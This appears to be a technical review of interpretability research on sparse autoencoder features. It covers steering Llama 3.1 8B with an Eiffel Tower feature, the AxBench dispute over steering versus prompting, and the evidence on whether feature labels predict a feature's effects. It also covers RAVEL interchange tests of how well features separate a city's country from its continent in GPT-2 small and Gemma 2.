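Louapre took his scoring method from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods that Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AXBENCH*. A language model acts as the judge and gives each answer three separate scores of 0, 1 or 2. The concept score *c* is for whether the answer refers to the chosen concept, the instruction score *i* for whether it responds to the user's request, and the fluency score *f* for how well it reads. The harmonic mean combines them:

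H = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

H counts as zero if any of the three scores is zero. Some made-up answers show why this is better than an ordinary average:

| Answer | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer, no mention of the tower | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Good answer, tower squeezed in awkwardly | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Repetitive text about the tower | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
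| Good answer, tower worked in naturally | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

An unsteered model would score well on the ordinary mean without ever mentioning the Eiffel Tower, but its harmonic mean would be 0. An answer's harmonic mean can only be 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, so failing completely on one score lowers it far more than doing a mediocre job on all three.

Louapre used GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, as the judge. He found its concept scores harsh and literal, because the judge sometimes did not count a mention of Paris or of a large metal structure as a reference to the Eiffel Tower. He also counted how often answers contained the word "eiffel". This count had a correlation of only 0.45 with the concept score, so the two evidently measure somewhat different things. Neither measures whether steering makes the model mention Paris.

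### How hard to push

Louapre began by adding the feature's direction at layer 15:

x → x + αv

The decoder direction *v* is scaled to length 1, so the steering strength α is the length of the added vector. Louapre reasoned that this vector shouldn't be longer than *x*, or it would overwhelm everything else the model was representing. In Llama 3.1 8B, the typical length of *x* roughly equals the layer number, so it is about 15 at layer 15.

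He tried strengths from 0 to about 15 on 50 prompts. Below 5, the model's behavior was almost unchanged. Between 5 and 10, it began to mention the tower, but fluency and instruction-following fell quite abruptly. At higher strengths, it stopped mentioning the tower and produced repetitive text such as "E E E E E", apparently the first piece of "Eiffel" repeated. The best harmonic mean, about 0.45, came at a strength of 8.5, but the curve was so noisy that this is only a rough estimate of the optimum.

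A strength of 8.5 is slightly more than half the typical length of *x*. Adding a vector half as long as *x* and at right angles to it changes the direction of *x* by about 27 degrees. That's a large change to make on every token, and it helps explain why the useful range is so narrow.

The best strength also depended on the prompt. When Louapre asked "Who are you?", a strength of 8 made the model answer as if it were a large metal structure, and 11 produced gibberish. When he asked for ideas for starting a business, 8 had no obvious effect, and 11 made the model clearly mention the Eiffel Tower.

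Louapre was puzzled that Anthropic could use five to ten times a feature's maximum activation. For feature 21576, that would mean strengths of about 25 to 50, but almost anything above 20 produced gibberish. His best strength was only about 1.8 times the maximum. This may be partly because a feature's maximum is a poor unit for comparing models. The maximum of 4.77 is already about a third of the typical length of *x*, so ten times that would be more than three times the length of *x*. If the bridge feature's maximum was a much smaller fraction of the activations in Claude 3 Sonnet, ten times that maximum could have been a more moderate change, but Templeton and colleagues' results don't show whether it was.

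### The comparison with a plain instruction

Louapre then ran the best setting on 400 new prompts and compared it with the unsteered model given a written instruction to mention the Eiffel Tower in every response. The instructed model did much better, with a harmonic mean of 1.67 against 0.44. The steered model scored 1.03 for concept, 1.35 for instruction and 0.78 for fluency, while the instructed model scored 1.55 for fluency. About 27% of the three-word sequences in the steered answers were repetitions.

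The steered model's three average scores look mediocre, and their harmonic mean would be about 1. The reported figure is only 0.44 because Louapre computed the harmonic mean for each answer before averaging. Any answer without a zero has a harmonic mean of at least 1, so at least 56% of the answers must have got a zero on at least one of the three scores. Louapre elsewhere puts the share of such failures at about 20%, presumably for one of the improved versions he tried next.

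His first improvement was to clamp the feature's value at 8.5 instead of adding 8.5 to it. The model then referred to the tower more often, with no loss on the other scores. As clamping is usually defined, the two methods differ at equal strength only where the text itself activates the feature. On "Eiffel", for example, adding 8.5 could raise a natural value of 4.77 to about 13, well into the range that produced gibberish, while clamping would hold it at 8.5.

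Louapre suggests that clamping may help by preventing such extremes. He also suggests that the model may have "suppressor" features that work against the steering, which clamping overcomes. The second explanation is harder to accept for steering at a single layer, because later features can affect the input to layer 15 only through the words the model writes, and clamping gives a feature no special protection in later layers. The first explanation isn't fully satisfying either, because fewer extreme values should have improved fluency, and the gain was in the concept score. Wu and colleagues found the opposite in Gemma models, where clamping scored 0.088 and adding scored 0.165, so clamping isn't generally better.

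Louapre also made the model's sampling less random and penalised words it had already used, which reduced repetition and improved fluency. These changes are useful for a chatbot, but they alter how the model picks its words and don't provide more information about the feature. Wu and colleagues had considered a repetition penalty but decided against it because ordinary users don't normally apply one.

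Finally, he steered two features together, from layers 15 and 19, and then all eight from the middle layers. Testing every combination of eight strengths would have taken far too long, so he used Bayesian optimisation, which estimates the score statistically from the settings tried so far and uses that estimate to pick the next one. Fluency and instruction-following improved slightly, the concept score fell slightly, and the harmonic mean was only marginally better. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) similarly found, on other tasks and with much larger sets of features, that success levelled off or declined as they added more.

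The small gain may mean that Louapre's features are mostly duplicates. A direction added at layer 15 is still present at layer 19, where it may already activate the Eiffel Tower feature. The features in the two layers also share some of their top example texts, which suggests duplication. The scores were noisy, so the search may also have missed the best setting.

Louapre's result is only weak evidence against Templeton and colleagues' suspicion that extreme steering strengths are necessary because a feature normally activates alongside others. He combined Eiffel Tower features only with each other, whereas a real mention of the tower would presumably also activate features for Paris, France and tourism. He had discarded the Paris features at the start, so he couldn't test whether adding one would have made the steering smoother.

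### The vaguely French answer

One answer to the business-ideas prompt looks relevant to the city. At a strength of 8, the answer never mentioned the tower, but Louapre thought it seemed "vaguely inspired by French food and culture". The tower feature might have activated the model's knowledge of where the tower is.

One such answer isn't evidence of a link to Paris. Lists of business ideas often include food, and the same prompt can give a different list each time, so the model might sometimes produce something equally French without steering. Louapre also knew which feature he was steering when he read the answer. Even if the effect is real, the feature's direction may just overlap with one for French things in general rather than one for Paris.

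Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found similar effects when they steered Gemma 2 9B with features for countries. When they clamped a "spain" feature and asked for a block of code, the model wrote a comment in Spanish and a program that prints "Hola mundo". The judge gave this answer a concept score of 0 because it never mentioned Spain. When they clamped a "China" feature and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model wrote a guide to Beijing that included the Forbidden City and the Great Wall.

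The prompt was already about places to visit, so steering only needed to change the subject to China. Once "Beijing" was in the answer, the model could continue with the city's sights as it would in any travel guide. The Beijing answer therefore need not reflect a route from a country to its capital and then to its landmarks, though it looks like one. In a long answer, only the first relevant word is a fairly clean effect of the feature, because everything after it may be an effect of the text already written.

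A better test of the tower feature would look at a single next token. A researcher could steer at a moderate strength on a prompt such as "The city I visited last year was" and compare the score for "Paris" with the average for other cities, then do the same with a feature for the Colosseum or Big Ben. If the tower feature favoured Paris, the Colosseum feature favoured Rome and the Big Ben feature favoured London, a general push towards tourism or Europe couldn't explain the pattern. A simpler first step would be to count city names in steered answers that never mention the tower. Louapre's remark about the judge implies that some of his answers mentioned Paris, but he gives no count.

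Testing whether the model relies on the feature for recall would still require ablating it, for instance on the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". Louapre didn't run any ablations.

### The dispute over steering

Louapre wanted to know why the Golden Gate demonstration worked so well when AxBench had found SAEs to be among the worst steering methods. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The harmonic mean averaged 0.894 for prompting, 0.615 for LoRA (a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights) and 0.165 for SAEs. By the same arithmetic as before, at least 83% of the SAE-steered answers must have had a zero on some score.

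These results don't contradict the Golden Gate demonstration. Louapre considers whether Claude 3 Sonnet's size or a carefully chosen feature might explain the demonstration's success. In *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a set of notes on a song about the dispute, one of the AxBench researchers makes the simpler point that Anthropic never compared its steering with prompting. A plain instruction might have made Claude talk about the bridge just as persistently, and more fluently.

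Jørgensen and Hansen's paper, from May 2026, is a reply to AxBench. They thought poor labels were hurting the SAEs' performance. Steering with a mislabelled feature will fail to produce the labelled concept, however well it produces the real one, and Wu and colleagues had themselves noted label quality as a caveat. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore replaced labels written by a language model with the tags that people attach to posts on 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, on subjects such as sport, history and cooking. For each feature, they measured how much of each post it was active on and looked for the tag that best matched this activity. They then dropped rare tags and features that seemed to have little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches.

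| | Wu and colleagues | Louapre | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
| What they steered | 500 concepts | One feature, then up to eight | Up to 50 feature–tag pairs per forum |
| Source of the label | Written by a language model | Top texts, checked by hand | Tags on human posts |
| Main intervention | Adding | Adding, then clamping | Clamping |
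| SAE result | 0.165 | 0.44 with simple adding | Close to LoRA on several forums |
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.67 | Still ahead of SAEs |

With the new labels, SAE steering improved greatly and roughly matched AxBench's LoRA score on several forums. Prompting was still better, and it also improved with the new labels, perhaps because a tag such as "baseball" is easier to follow than a wordy machine-written description. The paper's full title claims that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", which is misleading if the baseline is prompting, the simplest and strongest one.

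Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random features with their existing Neuronpedia labels and got scores close to those in AxBench. The two groups therefore agree about how an ordinary labelled feature performs, but disagree about whether ordinary features are the right ones to judge by. Wu and colleagues tested SAE features and labels more or less as they come, while Jørgensen and Hansen tested the best-matched features. The selected features steered better than random ones even with the old labels, so part of the gain must come from choosing better features, not just from relabelling them.

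Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the strength separately for each feature. Wu and colleagues also chose a strength for each concept in AxBench, although Jørgensen and Hansen understood them to have used one value for all and present this as another difference. The two studies differ more in how much data they used to choose the strength. Jørgensen and Hansen generated 20 answers at each of 20 strengths and used repeated cross-validation, in which some of the answers determine the strength and others provide the score. By their account, AxBench used five examples to choose the strength and five to test it. Because the useful range is so narrow and the scores are so noisy, five examples could easily lead to a bad choice.

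On the concept score alone, the selected features came close to prompting, so most of the remaining gap was in fluency and instruction-following. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "controlled damage" and don't recommend it for products. They value it as a way to check a feature's label without relying on the texts used to choose that label. Prompting easily beat steering in Louapre's experiment, but the instruction that got better answers out of the model couldn't have shown what feature 21576 does, so the result doesn't count against the feature.

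A landmark feature may still steer poorly. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only tags that occurred at least 50 times in their data, which favours popular subjects and probably excludes little-known monuments. They also tried their method on Llama 3.1 8B, the model Louapre had used, but with a different set of SAEs, and couldn't steer it well.

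## Features that respond to one concept and promote another

Louapre's Eiffel Tower feature is active on the last token of "Eiffel", but the words it directly promotes include "lump" and "stalk". A feature can therefore respond to one concept and promote another, and in some cases it would link the two by itself. For example, if a feature is active on "Paris" and makes the model more likely to write "Eiffel", it links the city to the landmark, but a search for two neighbouring features would miss that link.

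A feature can respond to one concept and promote another because its encoder and decoder vectors are separate. Training makes the decoder vector useful for reconstructing the activation at the same token. That activation contains information about the word the model has just read and predictions about later words, which on "Paris" might include the city's landmarks.

Most labels describe only the concept a feature responds to, because they are based on the texts that activate it. To find what the feature promotes, researchers can use the logit lens, which lists the tokens that the decoder vector promotes directly but ignores the later layers. To account for those layers, they can change the feature while the model runs, then record the new logits or read the steered text.

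### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each feature one score for each end. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the feature promotes most according to the logit lens. For the input score, the researchers took 20 to 100 passages that strongly activate the feature and found the most active token in each:

S_in = (most active tokens that are among the 20 promoted tokens) / (all most active tokens)

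For the output score, they ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and increased the feature by ten times the highest activation of any feature there. They then took whichever of the 20 tokens now ranked highest among the model's predictions and computed

P = (1 − r / |V|) · p

where *r* is the token's rank, *p* its probability and |V| the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is P with the feature increased minus P without it. Gemma 2, the model family they studied, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so even a rank of 1,000 lowers P by only 0.4%. In practice the output score is close to the increase in the token's probability.

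A feature active on "Paris" that promotes "Eiffel" would have an input score near 0, because "Paris" isn't among the tokens it promotes. Its output score could still be high. A feature active on "Paris" that promotes "whilst" could get the same scores. A low input score therefore shows that a feature promotes different tokens from those it responds to, but doesn't show whether they are related.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores were typically high and output scores near zero. In the last third, this pattern was reversed. Most features scored near zero on at least one of the two measures, and few scored high on both.

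Both scores were low in the middle layers. This is a problem for anyone looking for facts, because the vector for a landmark's name already holds them by that depth. A middle-layer feature might promote "Eiffel" only after several later layers have processed its direction. "Eiffel" might then be missing from the 20 tokens, and the output score would be low even if the link was strong.

One steering example shows how this could happen. A layer 8 feature is active on "primary" and directly promotes spellings of "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When the researchers steered strongly with it, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". This is a failure for steering, but it also shows a small association between "primary" and "school" that neither score measures. Features with high input and output scores behaved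 similarly. One for "contact" made the model write "lenses", and one for "mission" made it write "statement".

These pairs come from common phrases. Arad and colleagues checked this with pointwise mutual information, which measures whether two words occur together more often than by chance. The words that high-input-score features produced were more strongly associated with the features' top promoted tokens. A landmark feature could produce the same kind of pair. For example, a feature that is active on "Eiffel" and promotes "Tower" completes a name but gives no information about where the building is.

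### How much the output score helps

Arad and colleagues intended the output score mainly for choosing features to steer with. They steered the models on 50 neutral openings and counted how many of a feature's 20 promoted tokens appeared in each continuation. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random didn't raise the average. The test is partly circular, though, because the output score already measures whether increasing a feature makes one of these tokens likely.

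A fairer test used AxBench, whose judge looks for the labelled concept rather than for the feature's promoted tokens. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the SAE scores that Wu and colleagues had published for Gemma 2 9B. However, their own run without any filter also scored higher than the published one:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs, as Wu and colleagues published | 0.191 | 0.140 |
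| SAEs, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAEs, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting, as Wu and colleagues published | 1.075 | 1.072 |

In their own runs, the filter improved the score by 86% at layer 20 but only 21% at layer 31. The rest of the gain may come from a different sample of instructions or from variation in the judge. The filtered runs also leave out concepts whose features failed the filter, so they don't cover the same 500 concepts per layer as the other methods.

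Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, tried the same filter on the smaller Gemma 2 2B and found no gain. From their figures, filtering appears to have done slightly worse than keeping every feature. They used a different judge and chose steering strengths differently, so this doesn't refute the result on the larger model, but the output score hasn't yet been shown to be a general way to find features that steer well.

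### Is there a relation between the two ends?

Liu and colleagues mainly aimed to describe the concept a feature responds to, the concept it promotes, and the relation between the two. They gave 250 features from five layers of Gemma 2 2B to an agent, a language model that can run experiments on a feature and revise its descriptions for up to ten rounds.

To check a description of the input end, a language model writes prompts that should activate the feature and similar prompts that shouldn't. At least 80% of each set must behave as predicted. To check the output end, the agent increases the feature in texts where it is already active and records the 30 tokens whose logits rise most and the 30 whose logits fall most. The score is

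S_out = (rise covered by the description − fall covered by the description) / total rise

This measure differs from the output score of Arad and colleagues. In a made-up example, increasing a feature raises "Eiffel" by 4, "Louvre" by 3 and "whilst" by 3, and lowers "Colosseum" by 3. The description "Paris landmarks" covers 7 of the total rise of 10 and none of the fall, so it scores 0.7. "Famous landmarks" covers the same rise, but the fall of 3 in "Colosseum" is subtracted, so it scores 0.4, below the pass mark of 0.5. This penalty matters for studying links because without it a vague description would score as well as one that names the city.

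Both ends passed for 215 features. A language model, with review by the researchers, then put the relation between the two ends into one of three classes:

| Relation | Share | Example: active on | Example: promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent: the same concept at both ends | 29.3% | construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| Shift: different concepts with a recognisable connection | 63.7% | tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
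| Break: no established connection | 7.0% | "progress" | "whilst", "enquiry" |

A feature linking Paris to the Eiffel Tower would belong in the Shift class, but none of the published examples connects one named entity to another. The tourism feature responds to a general topic and promotes particular places. Another feature responds to currency terms and promotes "Somalia", "Iraqi" and "Mexican". Neither singles out one place, as a feature for Paris would have to.

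A layer 0 feature comes closer. It is active on both "Swaziland" and "Mswati", the name of the country's king, and it promotes "Prince", "Royal" and "King". Judging by its inputs, it may be a shared feature for a monarch and his country, but it might instead depend on spelling, because the two names have several letters in common and Liu and colleagues note that layer 0 features often respond to pieces of words. Testing it on the name of another Swazi king, or on a town in the country, would help to distinguish these explanations.

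The share of Shift features is probably too high. The agent kept revising its account of the relation until a judge accepted it or the rounds ran out, and a language model can find some connection between almost any two concepts. For example, one Shift feature is active on "alone" and promotes "horrible" and "disgusting", which the agent explains as isolation evoking strong negative feelings. A useful control would pair each input description with the output description of a random other feature and count how many pairs the classifier still labels as Shift.

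Liu and colleagues checked the descriptions against human judgement. Two of them rated 40 features without seeing the system's scores or each other's answers. They chose the same class of relation for 70% of the features, giving a kappa of 0.576, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed more often on whether the agent's account was plausible, and the system's pass-or-fail decisions on this matched one rater's for 95% of the features and the other's for 92.5%. The comparison of classes was only between the two raters, so it doesn't show how often the language model would have chosen the same class as either of them.

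### Reading both ends from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, interpret features without running any text through the model. They multiply a feature's encoder vector by each token's embedding, and a high result means that the token tends to activate the feature. To find which tokens the feature promotes, they use the logit lens.

They call a feature "semantic" at its input or output end if the top ten tokens there have similar spellings and similar vectors, and the feature's effect is concentrated on a few tokens. At the output end, an average of 24% of features per layer met these criteria in Gemma 2 2B, 26% in Gemma 2 9B and 21% in Llama 3.1 8B.

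The three quarters of features that fail may still have meaning. Liu and Deng set each cut-off at the median for one chosen layer, and stricter or looser cut-offs move the share that passes in Gemma 2 2B between 10% and 50%. The spelling test also favours features whose top tokens are spelled alike, such as "trusted", "Trust" and "distrust". A feature that promoted "Eiffel", "Louvre" and "Seine" would probably fail, although it would be much more relevant to links between related entities.

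The method gives different results in the two model families. Gemma 2 uses the same token vectors for input and output, and its SAE features tend to have similar encoder and decoder vectors, so the input and output readings are similar. Llama uses separate token vectors for input and output. Many of its early features match input tokens and almost none match output tokens, while the pattern reverses in late layers. In both families, the method finds few features that clearly match a city on one side and a landmark on the other.

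Liu and Deng tested the output readings by ablation. They took up to 100 semantic features per layer and switched each one off in the text that activated it most. They compared the resulting change in the logit of the feature's top promoted token with the change from switching off a non-semantic feature of similar strength. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The comparison is somewhat easy, because there was no particular reason to expect the non-semantic feature to affect that token, but it confirms that the weights of these semantic features predict a real effect.

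Other features affect which tokens the next layer attends to. Switching these off changed the attention pattern far more than switching off matched features did. A "Paris" feature could help the model recall the Eiffel Tower this way without promoting any recognisable word, so its output reading would be uninformative.

### Does a feature have the same effect every time?

Even a feature that promotes "Eiffel" in one sentence might do something else in the next. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this by ablating the same feature in up to 64 contexts. In each they recorded Δ, the list of changes in all the model's logits. The comparison was between the SAE's reconstruction with the feature and without it. Their score for consistency is the average cosine between the changes in different contexts:

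C = average of cos(Δᵢ, Δₖ) over all pairs of contexts i ≠ k

A feature that always changes the logits in the same direction has a C of 1, even if the size of the change varies. If C is low, further tests check for weaker patterns, such as changes that all lie within a few dimensions.

The researchers used three kinds of SAE at one middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 features. They took features that an automatic search had selected for the city-to-country task in RAVEL. Replacing these features' values in a prompt about Paris with those from a prompt about Tokyo helps change the predicted country from France to Japan while leaving other facts about Paris unchanged. The researchers excluded features with fewer than eight usable contexts.

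| SAE | Features tested | One constant direction | Changes within a few dimensions | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 6,620 |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 718 |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 1,211 |

The few remaining features followed other patterns, such as pushing in opposite directions along the same line. Only 25 of the 10,632 features (about 0.2%) had a constant effect.

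Hoang and colleagues did not compare effects with labels, so their result doesn't show that labels fail for the other 99.8%. A feature can also get a low C even if it reliably affects the right answer. Suppose that ablating a feature changes the logits of "France", "Lyon" and "wine" by (−1, −3, 0) in one context and (−1, 0, −3) in another. "France" falls by the same amount both times, but the cosine between the two changes is only 0.1. A better test for a single fact would be whether the logit of the correct country changes consistently relative to the logits of other countries.

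The selection also seems very broad. For the ReLU SAE, the search chose 12,900 features, almost a fifth of the total, and it's hard to believe that so many represent which country a city is in. Some of the inconsistency may come from features that have little to do with the fact.

Hoang and colleagues also studied features involved in an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. In one task, ablating nine of these together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. But across all such tasks, only three of 239 features had a constant effect on the logits. This makes sense because copying "apple" and copying "car" require different outputs.

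A model might store landmarks in the same way. If a feature helped retrieve the landmark of whichever city the text mentions, it would promote "Eiffel" after Paris and "Colosseum" after Rome. Averaged over many texts, its promoted tokens would look like a mixture of landmarks, and a labeller might call it "tourist attractions". That label would leave out the feature's most important property, that its effect depends on the city.

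### What a label can show about a link

None of these studies measures how often an ordinary feature label fails to predict the feature's effect. The closest estimate comes from Liu and colleagues' classification of 215 features. A label that correctly describes what a feature responds to would fail for 70.7% of them if it had to name the concept the feature promotes, but for 7% if the two concepts only had to be related in some recognisable way.

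Neither figure is the probability that a feature labelled "Paris" promotes "Eiffel". The feature could instead promote "France", "French" or "Seine", which are also related to Paris. Similarly, nobody could have guessed from the label "tourism" that the feature would promote Malibu and Puglia. A label based on the texts that activate a feature can therefore suggest which features to test for a link, but it can't establish one. A label based on promoted tokens doesn't show what activates the feature, since a feature that promotes "Eiffel" could respond to Paris, France or iron towers.

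A label that describes both what activates a feature and what the feature promotes is better evidence of a link, provided the label comes from interventions in texts where the feature is naturally active. Even then, a feature that responds to Paris and promotes the Eiffel Tower would support a link only from Paris to the tower, not the reverse.

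## Which country a city is in: a test on GPT-2 small

Editing a feature may change other answers besides the intended one. Suppose copying Tokyo's value for a feature into a prompt about Paris makes the model put Paris in Japan. If the model then also answers that Parisians speak Japanese, the feature probably represents more than the country. *RAVEL*, a benchmark that Jing Huang and colleagues released in 2024, measures how often this happens. A method scores well if it can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others.

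The entities are cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each of the 3,552 cities has a country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone, but no landmark. Some attributes are harder to separate than others, because a city's country determines its continent, while its latitude is a poor guide to its longitude. For each model, the researchers kept only the entities and prompts it usually gets right, so that the test covers facts the model can recall. This left 800 cities for Llama 2 7B, which had an average accuracy of 97.1% on them.

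### Swapping values between two cities

The benchmark relies on the interchange intervention, in which a researcher copies part of the model's activity on one prompt into its run on another. With an SAE, Paris and Tokyo, it works like this:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, such as "Tokyo is a large city". Encode the vector at "Tokyo" and record the value of every feature.
2. Run the base prompt, "Paris is in the country of", up to the same layer, and encode the vector at "Paris".
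3. Take the features that supposedly represent the country. Replace their Paris values with their Tokyo values, and keep the Paris values of all other features.
4. Decode the result, put it in place of the original vector at "Paris", run the remaining layers and read off the answer.
5. Do the same with "Paris is in the continent of", changing the same features.

If the SAE separates the two attributes perfectly, the answers should be:

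| Features copied from Tokyo | Country of Paris | Continent of Paris |
|---|---|---|
| None | France | Europe |
| Country features | Japan | Europe |
| Continent features | France | Asia |
| All features | Japan | Asia |

The test requires the second and third rows even though they are geographically impossible, which makes it harder to pass for a reason unrelated to the SAE. If the model derived the continent from the country, changing the country would also change the continent, however good the SAE's features were.

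An interchange intervention is more informative than an ablation because it tests for a particular new answer. Damage to the model could easily stop it from answering "France" but would rarely make it answer "Japan". The features also take the copied values on ordinary text, unlike the extreme values used to steer with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The combination can still be unnatural, since no ordinary sentence describes a city with Tokyo's country and everything else from Paris. The words "in the country of" stay the same, so the test examines what the model represents about the city, not how it represents the relation. Other experiments treat the relation as a separate feature to combine with the country.

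### Cause and isolation

Let E be the base city, E′ the source city and A the attribute to change, and write A(E) for the value of A for city E. The benchmark has two basic scores:

Cause(A) = share of swaps after which the model answers A(E′) when asked for A

Iso(A) = average, over every other attribute B, of the share of swaps after which the model still answers B(E) when asked for B

The overall score, which the benchmark calls Disentangle, is their average:

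Disentangle(A) = ½ · [Cause(A) + Iso(A)]

Isolation plays the same role as locality in fact editing, where an edit should leave unrelated facts unchanged. As a made-up example, suppose swapping the country features gives the source city's country in 80% of cases, while the continent stays the same in 60% and the language in 40%. Cause is then 0.8, isolation is 0.5 and the overall score is 0.65.

That result is less impressive than it looks, because only the part of the score above 0.5 is evidence of any separation. If the two cities differ on every attribute, a method that changes nothing gets 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, while a method that swaps everything gets 1 and 0. Both have an overall score of 0.5.

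On Llama 2 7B, the small SAE in *RAVEL* scored 48.6% across all entity types when tested on entities that the researchers had not used to choose the features. The best supervised method scored 60.1%. The average alone can mislead. For cities, the SAE's country and language features had fairly similar averages, at about 55% and 48%. But the country features had a cause score of 70.0% and an isolation score of 40.4%, so they changed a lot of other facts as well. The language features scored 5.0% and 91.8%, so they changed almost nothing.

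### Four autoencoders for GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, ran a smaller version of the test in September 2024. GPT-2 small is a 2019 model from OpenAI with about 117 million parameters. It is so poor at geography that they began every prompt with five worked examples, such as Toronto being in Canada. They kept only the 40 cities that had single-token names and whose country and continent the model gave correctly. They then tried to change the model's answer for the country without changing its answer for the continent, and vice versa.

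They tested four SAEs published by other researchers. The Bloom SAE was standard. The OpenAI SAE kept only the *K* largest activations on each token. The two Apollo SAEs were also trained to keep the model's output close to the original when the reconstruction replaced the activation. One of them, "e2e+ds", had to keep the activations in later layers close as well.

To choose features, Chaudhary and Geiger learned a mask with one number mᵢ for each feature. The edited value was a mixture of the values from the two cities:

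fᵢ = (1 − σ(mᵢ/T)) · fᵢ(Paris) + σ(mᵢ/T) · fᵢ(Tokyo)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusted the mask to make the model give the desired answers. Gradually lowering *T* during training pushed each σ value towards 0 or 1, so the mask ended up either copying each feature or leaving it unchanged. Training did not use feature labels to choose which features to copy.

Chaudhary and Geiger used two comparisons. As a baseline, they applied the same kind of mask to the model's "neurons", which here means the individual numbers in the residual-stream vector. An SAE is supposed to improve on these, so it should at least beat them. As an upper reference point, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns new directions specifically for the task. It starts with random directions, swaps the two cities' positions along them, compares the model's answer with the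 desired one, and adjusts the directions to reduce the error. The model's own weights don't change. If *W* is a matrix whose rows are the learned directions, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other, the edit is

h′ = h(Paris) + WᵀW · [h(Tokyo) − h(Paris)]

This gives Paris the same position as Tokyo along the learned directions and leaves the rest of its vector unchanged, so it avoids the reconstruction error that an SAE can introduce.

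The table gives the results for changing the country, in per cent. The last column gives the share of country prompts that the model still answered correctly with an unedited reconstruction.

| | Country changed, layer 1 | Continent kept, layer 1 | Overall, layer 1 | Overall, layer 5 | Country still known, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 | 73 | 100 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 73 | 70 | 95 |
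| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 | 64 | 56 |
| Apollo SAE, e2e | 84 | 24 | 54 | 44 | 67 |
| Apollo SAE, e2e+ds | 86 | 33 | 59 | 44 | 1 |
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 94 | 100 |

The scores for changing the continent were almost the same. Only the OpenAI SAE matched the neurons. The test set was a fifth of 1,600 swaps, so a difference of two or three points means little.

The neuron baseline may barely separate country from continent. To change the country, its mask copied 89% of the neurons from the source city, and the continent stayed the same in 46% of cases. To change the continent, it copied only 12%, and the continent changed as intended in 48%. Since 1,600 is 40 × 40, Chaudhary and Geiger apparently paired every city with every city, so many pairs must have shared a continent. For those pairs, the continent comes out right whether a mask copies everything or nothing. If nearly half the pairs were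 like this, a mask could score about 72 without separating the two, and the OpenAI SAE's similar scores would not be evidence of separation either. That SAE's mask also copied about 70% of the features active on the city, far more than a few country features.

Poor reconstruction explains some of the other low scores. With the Bloom SAE in layer 1, the model got only 56% of the countries right before any feature was swapped, so it was unlikely to get many right afterwards. One Apollo result is harder to explain. With the unedited reconstruction, the model got almost no countries right, yet swapping features in that reconstruction reportedly gave the correct new country 86% of the time. One of these two measurements is probably wrong.

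The high DAS score shows that GPT-2 small's vector for a city contains country information that DAS can change without changing the continent, so the model can't derive the continent from that information alone. The score stayed high for about the first seven layers, then fell because the model had moved the information to later tokens. The four SAEs failed to separate the two facts, even though the model represents them separately enough for DAS to do so. But 40 well-known cities in a weak model are a narrow test, and the SAE architecture evidently mattered, since the OpenAI SAE did much better than the others.

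### Newer autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included the test in *SAEBench*, a set of eight evaluations for SAEs, and ran it on a larger model, Gemma 2 2B. They tested the country, continent and language of cities, and the country of birth, field and gender of Nobel laureates. They selected 500 entities and 90 prompt templates and trained the mask for both cause and isolation. If a name had several tokens, they changed only the last token.

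Of the seven SAE architectures tested, Matryoshka SAEs did best and the original ReLU design did worst. A Matryoshka SAE has nested groups of features, and the smallest group must reconstruct the activation on its own. This makes the SAE more likely to keep general features instead of splitting them into specific ones, which may help keep a country separate from its cities.

SAEs with more active features per token also scored higher. The best results came from SAEs with more than 400, although researchers usually prefer between 20 and 200. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that stricter sparsity forces several concepts into one feature. Another likely reason is that more active features give the mask more to combine into a country direction. An SAE can therefore score well without a feature that anyone would recognise as "in France".

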